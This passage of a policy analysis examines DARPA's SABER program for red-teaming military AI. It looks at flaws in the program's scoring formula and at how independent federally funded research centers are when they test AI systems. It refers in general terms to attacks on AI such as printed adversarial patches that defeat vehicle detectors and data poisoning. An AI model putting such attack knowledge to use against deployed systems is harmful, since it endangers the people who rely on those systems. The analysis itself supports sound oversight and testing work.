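SABER has three groups of participants. Companies build the attack tools, and one company combines them into a single kit. Existing government research projects lend their vehicles and drones and support the experiments. A government team plans and runs the exercises, uses the tools against the vehicles and drones, and assesses the effects. Bastian's long-term goal for the toolkit is an automated agent that recommends attack methods for a given system.

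Bastian's chart of the program places FFRDCs and UARCs on the government team. In its call for proposals, DARPA says only that the team "may" include them, along with national laboratories and government experts. It strongly discourages the centers from bidding for the companies' work and will give them such contracts only by exception. It asks interested centers to inquire about joining the government team instead.

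MITRE's defense center, SEI, Lincoln Laboratory and APL are all the right kind of organization for that team, and given their experience, one or more of them may well take part. But none of the four appears in DARPA's call for proposals, its answers to bidders, Bastian's slides or the award announcements, and the contract records for BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin list no subcontracts.

APL helped develop a Navy system that shares the name SABER but has no apparent connection with DARPA's program. The Navy's SABER, short for Situational Awareness, Boundary Enforcement and Response, monitors ships' computer systems for cyberattacks (Smith, 2026, *Navy Deploys SABER Cybersecurity System Fleetwide*).

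The government team will both carry out the attacks and evaluate the exercises. DARPA acknowledges that the program's main score most directly measures this team's performance. The team will therefore help grade its own work, which makes the details of the score important.

### How the score works

Bastian gives the formula for red-team effectiveness, R, as

R = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T is the time needed to generate and deliver the attack, and C is the cost. DARPA will convert T and C to a scale from 0 to 1 after the baseline experiment. The θ's are weights that add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters. A more effective, faster or cheaper attack makes the denominator smaller and R larger.

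Suppose that an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 8 to 2 kilometers an hour. P is then 2/8, or 0.25. If T and C are both 0.5, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, the score is

R = 1/(0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 1/0.375 ≈ 2.67

The next table uses the same weights for other invented attacks.

| Attack | Speed under attack | P | T and C | R |
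|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, at moderate time and cost | 2 km/h | 0.25 | 0.5 each | 2.67 |
| Weaker, at the same time and cost | 4 km/h | 0.50 | 0.5 each | 2.00 |
| Weaker, but quick and cheap | 4 km/h | 0.50 | 0.2 each | 2.86 |
| No attack at all | 8 km/h | 1.00 | 0 each | 2.00 |

The quick, cheap attack scores higher than the strong one, although it leaves the vehicle moving twice as fast as the strong one does. That ranking may suit a commander who needs to slow many vehicles at once. But doing nothing, at no cost and in no time, gets the same score as an attack that halves the vehicle's speed. A value of R therefore means little unless the testers also report P, T and C. DARPA says it designed the score to reveal trade-offs among them, which suggests that the testers will record all three.

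The targets have a similar weakness. DARPA wants R to rise above its baseline by 10 percent in the second experiment of each exercise, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth. If the baseline were the weaker attack at moderate cost, the quick and cheap version of that attack would raise R by 43 percent, enough to pass the final target, without slowing the vehicle any further.

Meeting the target would also not prove that the new tools were responsible. The program's hypothesis is that a red team with advanced tools can assess a system more effectively than a team without them. But the team will get to know the vehicle over nine months, and DARPA expects it to learn from each experiment. The organizers could separate the effect of the tools from the effect of practice by giving a second team the same practice but only the old tools. DARPA's published design does not mention such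 a team.

Average speed is also only a partial measure of harm. An attack that hides an obstacle might leave the vehicle driving at full speed until it crashes, while a vehicle that slows down when its sensors disagree may be behaving sensibly. P also compares an attack with no interference, so it doesn't show whether a sophisticated attack on the AI does more than cheap, ordinary interference such as smoke.

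For the drone exercise, Bastian's slide contains what appears to be a mistake. It gives P as the mission failure rate divided by the mission success rate. Suppose that a drone succeeds in 80 percent of its missions without an attack, and that the red team improves its methods until the drone fails in 90 percent of missions instead of 60 percent. With T and C at 0.5 and the same weights as before, the two possible definitions give opposite results:

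| Definition of P | P at 60% failure | R | P at 90% failure | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide: failure rate under attack ÷ success rate without attack | 0.75 | 1.60 | 1.125 | 1.23 |
| Call for proposals: success rate under attack ÷ success rate without attack | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.125 | 3.20 |

Under the slide's definition, the red team's score would fall as it improved. DARPA resolves this in the call for proposals, where it defines P as performance with the attack divided by performance without it, a ratio between 0 and 1. DARPA also gives the announcement precedence over its attachments and the websites it incorporates. This definition of P dates from March 12, 2025, and DARPA updated the call twice in April.

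The same slide describes 1/R as a "proxy measure for operational security risk". That description is also easy to misread, because 1/R gets smaller as attacks become more effective, so a low value indicates a high risk.

The weights may change between the ground and drone exercises, so a higher R for drones would not show that drones are more vulnerable than ground vehicles. DARPA also measures the program's success by how much the attacks improve, so a vehicle that resisted every attack would be good news for its users, but the red team would probably miss its performance targets.

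### Contracts and results so far

DARPA's awards to three companies are public, and together they come to about $12.6 million.

| Company | Amount | Stated work |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $4,699,075 | Attack techniques and tools for assessing AI systems |
| Kitware | $4 million | Physical attack techniques, software and field tests |
| BAE Systems | $3,888,370 | Attack techniques and tools for assessing AI systems |

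The exact figure for BAE Systems comes from the award notice, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), and the one for Lockheed Martin from a contract record, HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026). DARPA received 51 bids for the program's contracts. It agreed to reimburse BAE Systems' costs instead of paying a fixed price because it had little experience on which to base an estimate of the work. That is a sign of how new this kind of testing is, though DARPA routinely uses such contracts for research.

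BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin, which received the first two SABER awards, are to develop ways of attacking and assessing military AI systems. The trade magazine *Military and Aerospace Electronics* presented the awards as defensive work. Its headlines, "BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning" (2026) and "Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning" (2026), could lead readers to think the companies will protect those systems.

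Kitware's announcement (2026) also opens with techniques to "protect against" attacks, but then says the company leads the development of physical attack techniques. Kitware has relevant experience because it made the Natural Robustness Toolkit. Its partner, Scientific Systems Company, specializes in autonomous systems. None of the announcements identifies the company that will combine the tools into one kit, and DARPA may have made other awards.

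DARPA has published no results on the program's web page, and the companies' announcements describe only planned work. The first two ground experiments were due in June and August 2026 under the estimated schedule, and the third is due in November. Whether the first two took place on time is not public.

The lack of published results is not evidence that the attacks failed, because participants in the experiments need a SECRET clearance and companies need DARPA's permission to publish anything about the program. DARPA's earlier GARD program was much more open.

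The program's intended users will probably learn the results first. They include the Defense Department's office for operational testing, US Cyber Command, and the Army office responsible for simulation and training. If the red team finds a way to stop a vehicle that soldiers may be using within three years, DARPA has a good reason to keep the method secret. It could still publish how much the vehicle slowed at each level of access without explaining how the team did it.

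## How independent the centers are of the agencies that pay them

As SABER's publication rule shows, a research center with no product to protect may still need an agency's permission to disclose its findings.

A testing center's independence has at least five parts: freedom from the vendors whose products it tests, freedom to choose its targets, freedom to reach unwelcome findings, freedom to publish them, and protection against losing money because of them. Federal rules thoroughly cover independence from vendors but leave much of the rest to the agencies that pay the centers.

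### The rules for FFRDCs

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying goods and services, sets the conditions for running an FFRDC. For decades they were in section 35.017. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 35 Crosswalk* shows that the government's 2025 overhaul moved them to sections 35.401 to 35.409. The new text is a temporary departure from the old rule, pending formal rulemaking, but the main duties are the same.

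The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, requires an FFRDC to work in the public interest "with objectivity and independence" and to be free of organizational conflicts of interest. An organization has such a conflict when its other business could bias its work, for example if a company tests a rival's object detector while selling its own. The center must also disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. In exchange, it gets access to government staff and facilities and to sensitive data, including suppliers' secrets. Julie Bowen, MITRE's general counsel, describes the same arrangement in MITRE's *FFRDCs* (2025).

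The center signs an agreement with its sponsor that defines the center's purpose and bars it from competing with ordinary companies for federal contracts. The ban doesn't cover the parent organization's other activities, so it doesn't stop MIT or Carnegie Mellon from doing commercial work outside the FFRDC. MITRE goes further and says that the whole corporation develops no products, has no owners and doesn't compete with industry.

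An agreement lasts up to five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether anyone else could do the work, and how well the center has maintained its objectivity and independence. The head of the sponsoring agency makes the final decision. The sponsor therefore judges the center's independence, including its independence from the sponsor.

These sections don't give a center the right to pick its projects or publish its results. Another section of the regulation encourages agencies to share research results with the private sector, but they must follow their own rules on national security and data protection.

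The Defense Department's supplement to the regulation, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, adds a rule about directors. The department may not fund an FFRDC if a member of the center's board also sits on the board of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the department has approved a conflict-of-interest policy for the center's members.

### Who oversees the three FFRDCs

MITRE's defense center, SEI and Lincoln Laboratory share a primary sponsor, according to *Federal Research Centers* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The sponsor is the deputy chief technology officer for science and technology, who works under the Defense Department's head of research and engineering. The same office develops the department's policy on federally funded research and development centers.

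Most projects begin with an office elsewhere in the department that needs the work and pays for it. The primary sponsor must approve each project before it goes on contract, after deciding that the work suits the center and that only that center can meet the need.

This arrangement gives attack testers some protection, because an office buying an AI system may want favorable results, while the primary sponsor has no obvious stake in that system. But the research and engineering office both writes the policy and applies it, so few people outside that office check how it treats the three centers.

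GAO found in 2022 that the research and engineering office could not count on getting yearly performance information about all ten of the department's FFRDCs. Some sponsors had resisted the office's requests for spending figures on individual projects. GAO recommended that the department require sponsors to report on performance every year, and the department agreed. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Gallo 2026), still listed this requirement as one that Congress could impose, which suggests that the department had not yet adopted it.

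### The rules for UARCs

APL is a UARC, so different rules apply. The Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010), which Gallo still cites as the department's policy in 2026, requires a UARC to have a policy on organizational and personal conflicts of interest. Under the plan, the UARC's primary sponsor reviews that policy when it renews the main contract, about every five years.

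UARCs have more freedom to compete. They may bid for science and technology work unless their contracts forbid it. They generally may not bid against industry for development or production work that uses expertise they gained under noncompetitive defense contracts, though the department can grant exceptions. A UARC that offers its capabilities to one company must offer them equally to all potential industrial partners.

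The office that pays for a task defines it and monitors the results. The primary sponsor helps set priorities but can't turn away work from other defense offices without sufficient cause. This could help adversarial testers, because the Navy, as APL's primary sponsor, could not simply block an Army office from hiring APL to test an Army system. The rule doesn't help when the Navy wants to avoid a test of its own equipment.

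Gallo also reports that the department oversees UARCs less closely than FFRDCs. An FFRDC's primary sponsor must approve all work in advance, while a UARC's sponsor oversees policy and contracts. APL may therefore have more room to choose its projects than the three FFRDCs, although its contract with the Navy could set tighter limits than the general plan.

### The four centers compared

The table combines these rules with the public work described earlier. "Unknown" means that public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

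| Freedom | MITRE | SEI | Lincoln Laboratory | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From vendors | Strong; its FFRDCs may not compete with industry | Strong; same limit | Strong; same limit | Fairly strong; looser limit, contract terms unknown |
| To choose targets | Weak for defense projects, which need the sponsor's approval | Weak for defense projects; outsiders' reports supply many AI flaw cases | Weak for defense projects | Mixed; paying offices define tasks, but APL funded its own patch studies |
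| To reach bad findings | Some evidence, from civilian cases; military tests unknown | Good evidence, from the Keras note and TrojAI; classified work unknown | Unknown; no published test of a military system | Some evidence, from TrojAI; Navy work unknown |
| To publish | Has published summaries of civilian cases; rules for military reports unknown | Publishes notes on commercial software; rules for sponsored tests unknown | Publishes methods and software; rules for test results unknown | Has published its own research; rules for Navy work unknown |
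| From loss of funds | Center fairly secure; single projects are not | Center fairly secure; single projects are not | Center fairly secure; single projects are not | Unknown beyond a review about every five years |

Independence from vendors is the best documented of the five kinds. For example, SEI's CERT/CC published its vulnerability note on Keras although Google disagreed. MITRE reported that an AI microscope did badly, though it withheld the maker's name.

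Testers without commercial ties may still depend on vendors for access. An FFRDC can't run a white-box attack on a contractor's model unless someone provides the parameters. The regulation allows centers to see suppliers' data, but they probably couldn't get it easily in practice. GAO's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2020) reports that the Defense Department started a three-year pilot program in December 2017 to streamline the sharing of contractors' sensitive data.

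### Does a center without products have a stake in the result?

The main argument for using these centers is that they have nothing to sell. The Department of Defense's web page *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* calls UARCs "trusted advisors and honest brokers." The *DoD UARC Engagement Guide* from NSRI, a UARC at the University of Nebraska, says UARCs can give objective advice because they have no duty to put shareholders first.

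The argument is valid but limited. Lincoln Laboratory loses no sales when a detector fails. According to GAO's 2022 profiles, Lincoln Laboratory and SEI also worked under contracts that reimbursed their costs without a fee, so they earned no profit from making a project larger or a customer more satisfied.

But a center that sells no product can still have a stake in a system it helped design. MITRE's defense center is classed as a systems engineering and integration center. Gallo writes that such centers help the government choose a system's design, write its technical requirements, and test and verify its performance. GAO's profile of SEI likewise describes work on software from requirements through design to verification. APL also develops equipment, including the Navy's cyber monitoring system mentioned in the previous section.

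Suppose engineers at a center advised the Army to rely on one camera, and their colleagues later find that a printed patch defeats it. Reporting the result would embarrass the engineers who gave the advice. Conflict-of-interest rules work better for financial interests than for loyalty among colleagues. A center could reduce the problem by giving the test to people who had no part in the design, or the sponsor could send it to another center.

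GAO's *Federal Research* found in 2019 that the Defense Department's study and analysis centers had conflict-of-interest policies and practices. This is mildly reassuring about the system in general, but none of the four centers in this report is a study and analysis center, and having a policy doesn't prove that it works in a difficult case.

A center can also have an interest in finding too many flaws, because alarming results create demand for more testing. In a 2024 memo on red teaming, MITRE recommended that independent parties test every high-risk AI system before a federal agency buys it, which would probably bring MITRE work. Lincoln Laboratory similarly advised NIST that FFRDCs should assess new technology. Both recommendations may be right, but both centers have a stake in how much testing the government decides it needs.

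### How an unhappy customer can affect a center

Long FFRDC contracts support the case for the centers' independence, but the centers still rely on their sponsors for money, and the work comes in much shorter pieces than the contracts, according to GAO's figures. At Lincoln Laboratory and SEI, the sponsor issued task orders every year. MITRE's center received its Army-managed work in 15-month orders and its Air Force work through options that the government renewed each year.

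The table shows each center's defense work in fiscal year 2021. The averages are calculated from GAO's totals. A staff-year is roughly one technical employee's work for a year.

| Center | Projects | Funding | Average funding per project | Average staff-years per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's defense center | 317 | $777.4 million | $2.5 million | 6.4 |
| Lincoln Laboratory | 636 | $726.5 million | $1.1 million | 1.8 |
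| SEI | 195 | $83.7 million | $0.43 million | 1.0 |

An average SEI project brought in about half a percent of the center's defense money, so losing one angry customer would barely affect SEI's finances. But it would immediately affect the person whose year of work the project funded, and it might affect a manager who had to find that person another project. A center's financial security therefore doesn't automatically protect the people who do the testing. The averages may also hide a few very large projects whose loss would hurt a whole center.

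Customers also have influence because most primary sponsors measure a center's performance by surveying the offices that pay for its projects. These offices rate the center on qualities such as responsiveness, working relationship, quality of documentation and adherence to schedule. One sponsor told GAO that a score of three out of five or lower prompts a discussion of whether the center needs to correct something. If a red team's serious finding delays a program, the office whose system failed could give the center low marks for working relationship and schedule.

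Ratings don't necessarily work that way, because a program manager may be grateful to learn about a flaw before soldiers do, and the surveys also cover whether a project met the office's technical needs. The sponsor could make the surveys more useful by asking separately whether the center reported anything unwelcome and whether the office acted on it.

High demand protects the centers, because if a dissatisfied office leaves, another may already be waiting. Congress limits how many staff-years the Defense Department may use at its FFRDCs, and the limit in fiscal year 2021 was 6,053. Gallo reports that defense officials told GAO in 2018 that demand was much greater than the limit allowed and that some work had to wait until later years. But the limit also makes attack testing compete with other work for a center's staff, and a sponsor can keep the testing small by giving it a low priority.

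### Job security and competition

The Defense Department awarded all four contracts in GAO's profiles of the three FFRDCs without competition, and the reviews behind them varied in quality. SEI's sponsor asked 91 offices that used SEI whether they had looked for alternatives, and those that answered concluded that there were none. Lincoln Laboratory's sponsor assembled a panel of independent technical experts, which was a stronger method because the offices surveyed about SEI were reporting on their own choices.

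Lincoln Laboratory's contract in those profiles ran to March 2025, and SEI's ran to June 2025. Gallo's February 2026 list still has MIT and Carnegie Mellon as the operators, so both universities kept their centers. Every defense spending law since 1993 has also barred the Defense Department from creating new FFRDCs, which makes it harder for the department to replace one it dislikes.

Many critics regard this security as a weakness. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, wrote in 1997 that the lack of competition for much of the FFRDCs' work was unjustified. An industry association has argued that private engineering companies can now offer the same independence. Competition might lower costs and raise quality. But in attack testing, it could also let an agency avoid bad news by choosing the bidder with the gentlest reputation, which is harder to do when the agency can't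 easily replace its center.

An FFRDC's operator can lose its contract if it performs poorly enough. In 2018 the Department of Energy gave the contract for Los Alamos National Laboratory to a new partnership after health and safety problems. The University of California was part of both the old and new management teams. Because the problems concerned safety, the case isn't evidence that agencies punish unwelcome research.

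The centers differ in how much they depend on one customer. Lincoln Laboratory gets nearly all its funding from the Defense Department. According to Gallo's figures, MITRE's defense center accounted for about 60 percent of federally funded research spending at the company's six FFRDCs in fiscal year 2024. MITRE as a corporation could therefore survive a quarrel with the department more easily than Lincoln Laboratory could. But its defense staff might not feel safer, since MITRE can't simply use money for a civilian health center to pay for military red teaming.

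The country's 41 FFRDCs spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, 0.34 percent more than the year before, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, from NCSES, the government's science statistics agency. Prices rose faster, so total funding did not grow in real terms. Some centers may have gained funding while others lost it, but managers have more reason to worry about losing any one customer when there is less new money to replace it.

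### What the known cases show

Several published findings went against somebody's interest. For example, the final report on TrojAI openly describes what the program left unsolved, even though managers of the program, which paid for the work, helped write it with staff of APL and SEI.

Sponsors have reasons to want the truth. An intelligence agency that trusts a useless trojan detector puts its own systems at risk. The incentive is weaker for an office whose managers will have moved to other jobs before anyone attacks the system they bought. Bad news about a research problem is also easier to publish than bad news about a weapon in service.

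The clearest documented example of a sponsor's influence comes from RAND, which runs FFRDCs but is not one of the four centers. Zhang and colleagues left decoys out of their study of attacks on military AI, partly because the sponsor preferred it. That preference helped limit the study's skeptical conclusion to attacks that hide things, without any result having to be changed.

RAND deserves credit for disclosing the limit, since readers who know about it can adjust for it. A sponsor that expects an answer it dislikes can decline to ask the question, so it has little need to censor the report. Without such disclosure, this influence over scope is hard to detect because every number in the report can be accurate.

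These examples can't show how often sponsors block unfavorable findings, because outsiders see only the findings that were released. The concern dates back to at least 1996, when GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* listed whether the Defense Department adequately safeguarded the centers' objectivity as one of four issues that deserved attention.

### The path of one bad finding

Suppose that a program office wants to put an AI model on drones to find vehicles, and hires an FFRDC to test it. The model finds 92 percent of vehicles in ordinary video. When a vehicle has a certain printed pattern on its roof, the model finds 41 percent. A senior official will decide whether to field the drones. The finding could run into trouble at any of these stages:

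| Stage | Who has control | What could stop or weaken the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the test | The program office writes the task; the primary sponsor approves it | The task covers fog and darkness but no attacker |
| Getting access | The program office and the vendor | The testers get an old version, or only black-box access |
| Writing the report | The testers and their managers | Managers soften the wording or move the result to an appendix |
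| Receiving the report | The program office | It calls the attack unrealistic, asks for more tests or limits who may read the report |
| Deciding | The senior official | The official sees only a summary, or accepts the risk |
| Publishing | The agency and its security reviewers | They keep the result secret |

A stop can be justified. The official may know that analysts will check each video, or that the enemy is unlikely to discover the pattern. Secrecy may also keep the enemy from learning the pattern. But outsiders can't always tell a good reason from a bad one.

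An accurate summary can also hide a finding. If 5 percent of the test videos contain the pattern, the model's average detection rate is 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 41, or about 89 percent. If the summary gives only this average, the official would not know that an enemy could cut detection by more than half with a printed pattern.

Small losses at each stage add up. If the finding has to pass through four people, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of passing it on intact, it reaches the official intact in 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, of cases. Raising each person's reliability to 95 percent increases this to 81 percent. Sending a separate copy by a route that works 80 percent of the time would instead raise it from 66 percent to 93 percent. In reality the chances are not independent, because deadline pressure could affect everyone at once, and this makes a route outside the program office even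 more valuable.

Such a route may exist for the three FFRDCs. Research and engineering officials told GAO that they collect technical information on the results of FFRDC research every year. GAO doesn't describe how detailed the information is, and if it is collected only once a year, it could arrive after the drones are in use. Auditors are another possible route, but GAO's 2022 review did not include classified contract documents.

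The agency that receives a center's report must also be able to understand it. A sponsor that sets up an FFRDC has to make sure the government has the expertise to evaluate the center's work. Yet in 2024 the Defense Department's AI office said that the department's testers lacked knowledge of AI. An official without that knowledge might not notice when a test finds no flaws because the search for attacks was weak, so a center could please its customer by testing less thoroughly.

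### Rodriguez's criteria for a red team

Mikel Rodriguez set out four requirements for an AI red team while he was at MITRE, in the same undated MITRE article that describes a red team for critical infrastructure. He argued that the team should:

- operate independently, outside any particular government agency or commercial company, and keep sensitive data secure while being open about risks
- know the attack methods that real adversaries know, and collect all available information about existing AI systems
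- maintain a model of threats that covers both how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do
- base its recommendations on measurements that matter in real operations, not only on academic ones

All four centers meet the first requirement in a legal sense, since universities or a nonprofit corporation run them. They meet it less well in practice if "independently" means that nobody inside an agency can limit their work. Rodriguez also wanted one team to serve government, universities and industry, but an FFRDC can accept outside work only as far as its sponsoring agreement allows.

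Rodriguez may have led the Defense Department's own AI red team as a MITRE employee serving the department's Joint AI Center. The team's leader would then have come from outside the department, but its customer would have been inside. If the team belonged to the Joint AI Center, it did not meet his own standard. SABER departs from that standard more clearly, because a government team will run the exercises and carry out the attacks.

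The centers are well informed about attacks. ATLAS gives MITRE a broad view of attack methods, CERT/CC hears about flaws before the public does, and FFRDC status can give a center access to suppliers' files. Gaining this knowledge is somewhat at odds with the demand for openness, because a company may share more with a red team that promises secrecy, and the team can then publish less.

ATLAS is only part of the threat model Rodriguez describes, because its ratings don't measure how often attackers use a technique or how much damage it does. His requirement for operational measurements is the hardest for outsiders to check. APL's patch studies report good numbers but didn't involve military equipment. MITRE's civilian cases cover real products and include almost no numbers. The criteria also happen to favor an organization like MITRE, which is neither an agency nor a commercial company. That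 doesn't make them wrong, and a vendor or program office would have a stronger interest in rejecting them than MITRE has in accepting them.

### MITRE's proposal to publish test reports

MITRE's July 2024 memo was advice for whichever administration took office after that year's election. Its recommendations would change two stages in the drone example. High-risk systems would have to undergo independent red teaming before purchase, so a program office could no longer avoid an attack test by leaving it out of the task. Agencies would then release reports on red teaming, testing and assurance "where appropriate."

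Under the memo's timetable, agencies would share results within six months, as widely as possible inside the government and, where feasible, with trusted companies. A new national AI center would publish as much as it feasibly could within a year. For the Defense Department, MITRE suggested that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency oversee the reporting, in consultation with the department's AI office. Both are part of the department, but neither is the program office seeking approval for a particular system.

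The weak point is "where appropriate", because the memo does not specify who decides what is appropriate or how a center could appeal. If the agency that bought the system decides, it can call any embarrassing report inappropriate. A stronger version would give the decision to an office that had no part in the purchase and require it to record a reason for each refusal, so Congress could later check whether the reasons were about security.

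MITRE's publications go through a release process. The memo contains only policy advice, but it carries a case number and the words "approved for public release". The marking doesn't show whether MITRE or a sponsor gave the approval, or whether anyone asked for changes. The procedure for a red-team report on a weapon is surely stricter.

A report could leave out the system's name and the attack method but still give the testers' level of access, the number of attempts, the success rate and whether a later test confirmed a repair. In the drone example, readers would learn that an unnamed vision model's detection rate fell from 92 to 41 percent. Even this might be too much if the department had only one such model in service, because an enemy could guess which one it was and start looking for the pattern.
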